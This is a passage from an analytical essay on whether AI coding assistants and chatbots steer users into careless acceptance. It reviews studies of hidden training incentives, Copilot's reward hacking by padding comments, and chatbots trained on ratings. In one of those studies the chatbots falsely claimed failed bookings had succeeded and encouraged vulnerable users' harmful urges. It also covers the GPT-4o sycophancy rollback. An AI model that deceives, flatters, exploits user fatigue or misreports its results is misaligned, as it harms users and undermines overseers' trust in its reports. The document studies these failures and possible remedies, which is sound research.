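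The study can't show that accepting often makes people careless, because weaker programmers may accept more and also recognise fewer mistakes, and a single session can't show whether anyone's checking changed. Clover adds a direct measure of missed errors. A company could use a similar measure with the same people over several months and report separately how many good suggestions and how many planted errors they accept.

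### Measurements that would separate the four cases

The programmer's acceptance rate rises in all four cases, but other measurements would show different patterns. These patterns are predictions, since no study has yet tracked all four measurements in the same users.

| Measurement | Idiom case | Earned-trust case | Fatigue case | Steering case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | She catches as many as before | She may miss more, but the assistant makes fewer real errors | She misses more as prompts accumulate | She misses more at the times when doubtful code tends to arrive |
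| Time spent reading | Shorter for forms she has learned | Shorter after the assistant's errors have fallen | Shorter whatever the risk | Shortest for the suggestions most likely to be wrong |
| Later reversals | Steady or fewer | Fewer | More | More, mainly among suggestions she barely read |
| Work without the tool | She still writes the new form | She writes code as she did before | She reads carefully again, unless the habit has stuck | She reads as carefully as she ever did |

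Planted errors show most clearly how much users check, but they can make well-founded trust look like fatigue. A programmer whose assistant has become excellent will probably read less and miss more planted errors. To tell whether she is complacent, the company also needs to know how often the assistant makes mistakes of its own, which it could estimate by having experts examine a random sample of suggestions.

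The same sample could help to identify the steering case. Suppose the programmer misses 20% of errors in the morning and 80% late in the afternoon, and sees equally many suggestions in each period. If the company plants errors at random times, she will miss half of them. If the assistant's own errors are equally common in both periods, she will miss half of those too. But if nine in ten of them arrive in the afternoon, she will miss

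0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

A gap between these two miss rates would be a warning sign but not proof, because she might do her hardest work in the afternoon, when both she and the assistant would make more mistakes. The company could then delay some suggestions at random and see whether the gap shrinks.

Planted errors work better for groups than for individuals. To detect a rise in one person's miss rate from 20% to 30% by the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 290 planted errors before the change and as many after it. At one per working day, that would take more than two years. With 290 users at the same rate, it would take two days. The company would also have to remove every planted error before it did harm, and planting too many would make users more watchful.

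Reading time is easier to record but harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers' median time to respond to a pull request rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, but they probably spent most of that time waiting rather than reading. In the Clover study, students who responded to suggestions faster also ran their programs more often, so some of them may have checked the code by running it instead of reading it. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

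Researchers can see whether accepted work lasts by counting later reversals over a long period. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), for example, followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until AI tools wrote most of their code. If the share of changes later reversed stayed flat over such a period, that would be some evidence against a sharp decline in quality. But people only reverse errors they notice, so a team that checks less may also reverse less. Programmers also undo good code when their plans change. Researchers would therefore learn more by counting only the reversals that fix a fault, and by waiting long enough for faults to appear.

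Taking the tool away shows what the user has kept, such as the one-line form in the idiom case. For the other cases, a company could ask the programmer to review a colleague's code with known errors. If she finds as many as she did before she had the assistant, she still has the skill and has only been using it less. If she finds fewer, she may have lost some of the skill, as we would expect of beginners from the trials of AI and learning. The people who depend most on an assistant may refuse to work without it, so a test of volunteers could miss them. Switching the assistant off for a whole team on a few randomly chosen days would avoid this.

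## Influence nobody intended: side effects and training incentives

Suppose these measurements showed that an assistant offers doubtful code when a programmer checks least, although nobody at the company planned it. Whether the assistant has manipulated her depends on whether manipulation requires intent, a question we have so far set aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an algorithm tries out notifications and layouts for a digital platform and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention longest. The algorithm could easily end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

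### Is intent necessary?

One answer is that manipulation never requires intent, which explains why the programmer's complaint doesn't depend on what anyone at the company was thinking. But this definition needs some other feature to distinguish the assistant from a hot office, which may also make her accept more bad code at five o'clock but isn't manipulating her.

Even people seem able to manipulate without consciously meaning to, which counts against the opposite answer, that the assistant can't manipulate anyone because manipulation requires intent. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, neglect her. She doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the gifts still look like a manipulative attempt to do so. Marcia Baron thinks that aiming to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, is enough for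 manipulation, and that the manipulator may be unaware of this aim.

These examples only weaken the demand for conscious intent, because the woman presumably has some motive. In a case more relevant to software, two companies have identical assistants that save doubtful code for late afternoon, one because engineers wrote a rule and the other because training produced the same timing. Users of both have the same reason to object, and a company shouldn't escape the charge of manipulation by letting training produce its tactics.

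A third group of philosophers says that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". This view avoids claiming that software has a mind, but it leaves open whether the programmer has the same complaint against the assistant as she would have against a manipulative colleague. If she does, the looser sense makes little practical difference, and if she doesn't, we still need to know why.

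Michael Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than intent. On his view, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to that person. An assistant trained only on acceptances fits this description well, since its score is the same whether the programmer accepted the code because it was right or because she was tired. But the account may cover too much. The same training could teach an assistant to offer the one-line form in the idiom case simply because users tend to accept it. That training would also take no account of reasons, but the programmer tried the form and found good reasons to use it, so it seems wrong to say that the assistant manipulated her.

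We could instead call an assistant manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative influence. This puts responsibility on people who could have acted differently, but it has odd results as a definition. If the designers took every reasonable precaution and the timing emerged anyway, the assistant would not be manipulative. It would become manipulative if the company then ignored an audit that reported the timing, even though the software and its effect on users hadn't changed.

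Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that AI models sometimes mislead people when nobody designed them to, and asks how we should judge such influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. He adds that an influence with a good aim, such as healthier behaviour, can still work by manipulative means. This suggests judging the influence separately from the people behind it. The timing affects the programmer's judgement in the same way whatever anyone intended, but the company's blame depends heavily on what its staff intended, knew or should have checked.

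The company also needs to know whether the influence is likely to grow as training continues, and that depends on whether training rewards it.

### Side effects and incentivised influence

Ammann has argued that companies that run recommender systems profit from predictable users, so their systems tend to make people's values simpler and more alike. Micah Carroll, who led the work on reward functions that change, replied that Ammann had conflated two kinds of influence. A side effect is a change in users that training doesn't reward the system for producing. Incentivised influence is a change that raises the system's score, so training can select for it.

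Carroll said that most recommender systems pick the item a user is most likely to engage with now. They often push people towards the same popular items, but usually as a side effect, much as television changed how people get their information. He also doubted that incentivised influence would always make people more predictable, since a system could gain as much from users whose tastes change constantly, as long as they are easy to please.

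If people never got tired, the agent in the fatigue case would still send the programmer the same prompts, because it has to ask before it acts, so her tiredness is a side effect. In the steering case, the assistant would gain nothing by saving doubtful code for late afternoon. Training would not have produced that timing, which makes the assistant's influence incentivised.

A company can create an incentive for a side effect without meaning to. Suppose it tests several designs for its permission prompts and keeps the one with the highest approval rate. If users approve more because long, frequent prompts wear them down, the company will have selected a design for that effect.

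In her answer to Carroll, Ammann made the related point that whether an influence counts as incentivised depends on where we draw the boundary around the optimiser. A model may optimise only for the next click, while the company that runs it compares versions over months and keeps the most profitable. Carroll warned against blaming profit alone. Well-meaning designers could also reward the wrong changes, because it is hard to specify which changes in people are legitimate.

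A side effect can be as harmful as incentivised influence, or more so. Constant prompts, for example, may cause more missed errors than bad timing does. But the two need different remedies. Sending fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, whereas banning doubtful code after four o'clock might achieve little, because an assistant still rewarded in training for acceptances could learn to offer it after lunch or in longer blocks.

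### A test for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a learning system comes to act on an incentive its designers didn't intend. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, as its designers want, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, users would accept more of an assistant's suggestions if they checked them less, so an incentive to make users less careful is present. If training scores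 each suggestion separately, a suggestion gets no credit for making the user less careful later, and the incentive should stay hidden. Training that adds up acceptances over months could reveal it, though the assistant might still fail to learn to exploit it.

To find out which training methods reveal such incentives, they built a simple prediction test. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will not vary at the next step, which makes it trivial to predict.

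If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 at every step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its loss, so the first step is worse:

1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25.

From then on the second number is always zero, and each step has a loss of only

1 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.25.

After two steps, the learner that tampers has a total loss of 3.5, compared with 4 for the honest one. A learner that finds this trick fails the test.

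Ordinary learners almost never failed. They adjusted each prediction to reduce its current error, which pushed both predictions towards zero. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side. At regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring fifth replace the worst-scoring fifth, and the method makes small random changes to settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. Learners in large populations now often failed, because some had happened to predict above 0.5, which lowered their losses and led to their being copied. Selection among learners had revealed the incentive, since the loss function was the same as before and each learner was still correcting only its current error.

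In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its own future self. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point now and raised it by a full point at the next step. The researchers wanted agents that ignored the future and so never cooperated. They set one common method, Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, to consider only the current reward. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and the method credited the current action with reward that came from the earlier one. So designers can't be sure that a system trained to maximise immediate reward will ignore its long-term influence.

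Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner tampered, the next got the benefit. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with small populations and very short intervals.

The remedy did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. Simulated users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who liked their recommendations used the service more. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, but among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed users more than equally accurate ones without it. Farquhar,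 Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, later used the same simulation and found that rotation slowed the change at first but eventually made the recommenders more accurate. They then showed users more of the same topics, and users' interests changed more overall.

These toy experiments show that a company can't determine an assistant's incentives from its scoring rule alone. If a company trains on single suggestions but keeps whichever version gets the most acceptances over a month, it has added a selection step much like the one in the experiments. The experiments don't show that any coding assistant has learned to make its users careless.

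Some steering doesn't need that step. If the programmer is already tired at five o'clock, she accepts doubtful code at once. A training method that ignores the future entirely could learn to offer such code at that hour, because doing so exploits a weakness she already has.

### What Copilot's developers rewarded

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the original Copilot "was optimized for the highest acceptance rate possible". The company came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. For example, an assistant that only completes closing brackets might have nearly all its suggestions accepted but save users almost no work.

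GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including how many accepted characters stay in the code. It reports that a newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The change discourages suggestions that a programmer accepts and soon deletes. It does less to discourage errors she never notices, because code that nobody reads closely also tends to stay.

Some of GitHub's other checks don't depend on the user's attention. Before release, the company inserts suggestions into real projects and tests whether the code builds and passes the projects' tests. A separate language model rates the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness. A model that got users to accept broken code would probably do badly on these checks, although tests miss some errors and a model's ratings can be wrong.

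GitHub still decides what to release partly by comparing how often real users accept each version's suggestions and how many of the suggested characters they keep. A version that made people less careful could have an advantage in that comparison. The earlier checks reduce this risk by removing some bad versions before users see them.

The company also describes an early model that learned to write longer completions by adding too many comments. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the designers wanted. The designers then penalised unnecessary comments. Such padding is a nuisance, but unlike in the steering case, users can see it and delete it.

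### When timing is considerate

An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by choosing when to make suggestions, without writing better code. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tested a filter that predicts from a programmer's behaviour whether she would accept a suggestion, in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*. The filter uses signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, and never inspects the code. If the predicted chance of acceptance is 10% or less, the assistant doesn't generate a suggestion.

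Before the researchers introduced the filter, programmers at their research centre accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and programmers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%.

The filter probably doesn't explain the whole rise. On test data, it blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that programmers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. If programmers had been as likely to accept each unfiltered suggestion as before, these figures predict that the tool would have shown about 1,430 suggestions in the later period, which is very close to the real number, but that programmers would have accepted only about 27% of them. Programmers also accepted more suggestions in total than before, and removing suggestions can't cause that by itself. Perhaps they were more receptive because the tool interrupted them less, or their tasks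 had become easier, or they had grown used to accepting. Only nine people used the tool regularly, and the researchers compared two periods without a control group and didn't measure the quality of the accepted code.

The filter's purpose seems considerate. Programmers who typed fast without pausing were less likely to accept suggestions. Al Awad and colleagues think this is because they were concentrating, and the filter avoids interrupting them. The 10% threshold is also low, so the filter mainly removes suggestions that programmers would almost certainly reject. A much higher threshold would show suggestions mostly when programmers accept them most readily, whatever the reason.

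A programmer may pause because she has finished a thought and has time to read, or because she is exhausted. In the study, the best predictor of whether she would accept a suggestion was how often she had accepted recent ones. A run of acceptances may mean that the assistant suits the task or that she has stopped reading. Training a filter to predict acceptance does not reward it for distinguishing between these cases.

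Suppose an assistant can make 200 suggestions, half of them right, either in the morning or late in the afternoon. A right suggestion saves the programmer one minute, and a wrong one wastes two.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Acceptance rate | Minutes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Late afternoon | 90 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 73.5% | 90 − 114 = −24 |

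A filter that maximises acceptance shows her suggestions in the afternoon, even though she would gain more from them in the morning. To time suggestions considerately, we therefore need to measure whether she accepts the right ones, for example by planting errors in some and checking whether she rejects them.

She should also be able to see the rule and switch it off. The company can easily tell her that it waits until she stops typing. If it waits until she has accepted several suggestions in a row, it would need a better explanation, and it should first find out whether she checks suggestions less during such runs.

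### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can also train on ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

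In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. A coding agent could face a similar incentive if users can't see its test results and rate it higher when it reports that every test passed.

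In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the urge, and the descriptions of these users suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' urges and give everyone else appropriate advice. It did so regardless of the descriptions' exact wording, even when they didn't call these users gullible.

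Averages can hide this kind of targeting. If an assistant raised the acceptance rate of its 2% least careful users from 40% to 90% and left everyone else at 40%, the overall rate would rise by one percentage point. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem in the therapy chatbot either, because its scores after training with 2% of such users were the same as the original model's.

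The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety data to the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

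The results show that ratings can teach a model to deceive and to single out vulnerable people, but they don't show how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call one of those settings unrealistic. The users weren't real, and the conversations were only one or two turns long. Training over up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether optimizing over longer conversations would make the influence worse.

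OpenAI had a problem of this kind with real users a few months later. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that "had been holding sycophancy in check".

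Ratings weren't the only cause. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that several training changes combined to produce the effect and that the chatbot's memory feature made it stronger. Neither the company's usual evaluations nor its small user trials revealed the problem. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update because the other results were good.

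OpenAI wrote in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that qualities such as trying to be supportive can have "unintended side effects". The flattery was clearly unintended, but if it earned good ratings, it was not a side effect in Carroll's sense, because training rewarded it. OpenAI's account is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it, since nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

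### Removing the reward for changing people

To penalise every bad influence on users, designers would first have to list them all. Farquhar and colleagues propose instead to stop rewarding a system for its influence on certain parts of the world, which they call "delicate". Something is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs.

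Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Their agent scores each plan as though the person were still blocking the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

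In general, let a be an action, a₀ a harmless default action, and Z the delicate part of the world. An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises U(a, Z(a)), where U is the score and Z(a) is what Z becomes if the agent does a. The alternative is to maximise

U(a, Z(a₀)),

in which Z takes the value it would have had under the default. This is a path-specific objective, because it counts the effects of an action except those that reach the score by way of Z.

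For a coding assistant, Z could be how carefully the programmer checks suggestions. Suppose she accepts 40 of 100 ordinary suggestions. If the assistant starts with a run of trivial completions, she relaxes and accepts 55 of 100. The designers estimate that she would have accepted only 38 of that second set if she had checked as carefully as usual. A standard objective favours the trivial run because 55 is more than 40, while the path-specific objective favours the ordinary suggestions because 38 is less than 40.

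The objective doesn't forbid or penalise changes in people. Even if the designers treated the programmer's taste as delicate, an assistant could still teach her an idiom while offering good code, but it would gain nothing from changing her taste. The approach is therefore less restrictive than an objective that prohibits any influence on how her values develop.

This objective also leaves a gap in the steering case. If the person in the example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it didn't cause the fall. Similarly, if the programmer is tired at five o'clock for reasons unrelated to the assistant, an assistant with this objective could still gain by offering her doubtful code then. To remove that incentive, the designers would have to score every suggestion as though she were checking it as carefully as she ever does, or reward the assistant for correct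 code rather than for acceptances.

Farquhar and colleagues' method also doesn't address harmful side effects. It is safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to damage it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. A user's checking doesn't seem that robust, because it wears down in the fatigue case even though nobody intends to weaken it.

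In the news simulation, three versions of the method reduced the change in users' interests without noticeably lowering accuracy. None stopped the change completely, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

Applying the method to real people would be harder. The designers need a causal model of how the assistant affects its users, and some way to observe states of mind. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish what Z would have been under the default, so the designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also decide which kinds of influence the assistant may be rewarded for. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, because a service may earn loyalty by being good. A company might use this distinction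 to excuse an assistant that its users feel unable to work without.

### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act doesn't wait for philosophers to agree about intent. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain AI systems that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, the ban in this wording applies if the system:

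- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour;
- does so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide as they otherwise would not have;
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's ban covers "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but DLA Piper reports that the European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines didn't require any human intent to deceive, only that the system use such techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines aren't binding. They call for a case-by-case assessment, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the ban.

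On this reading, the assistant in the steering case could fall under the ban even though nobody designed its timing. The timing impairs the programmer's judgement and leads her to accept code she would otherwise reject. The requirement of significant harm would probably exclude most instances, since a few wasted minutes on a hobby project hardly qualify, though a wrong dose from a hospital's software might. It is less clear how the rule would treat an assistant that wastes a few minutes a week for each of a million programmers.

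The ban would be harder to apply to the fatigue case. If a tired user approved a command that destroyed her company's data, the harm could be significant. But the prompts are visible and may describe the command accurately, so a regulator would struggle to show that they are a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
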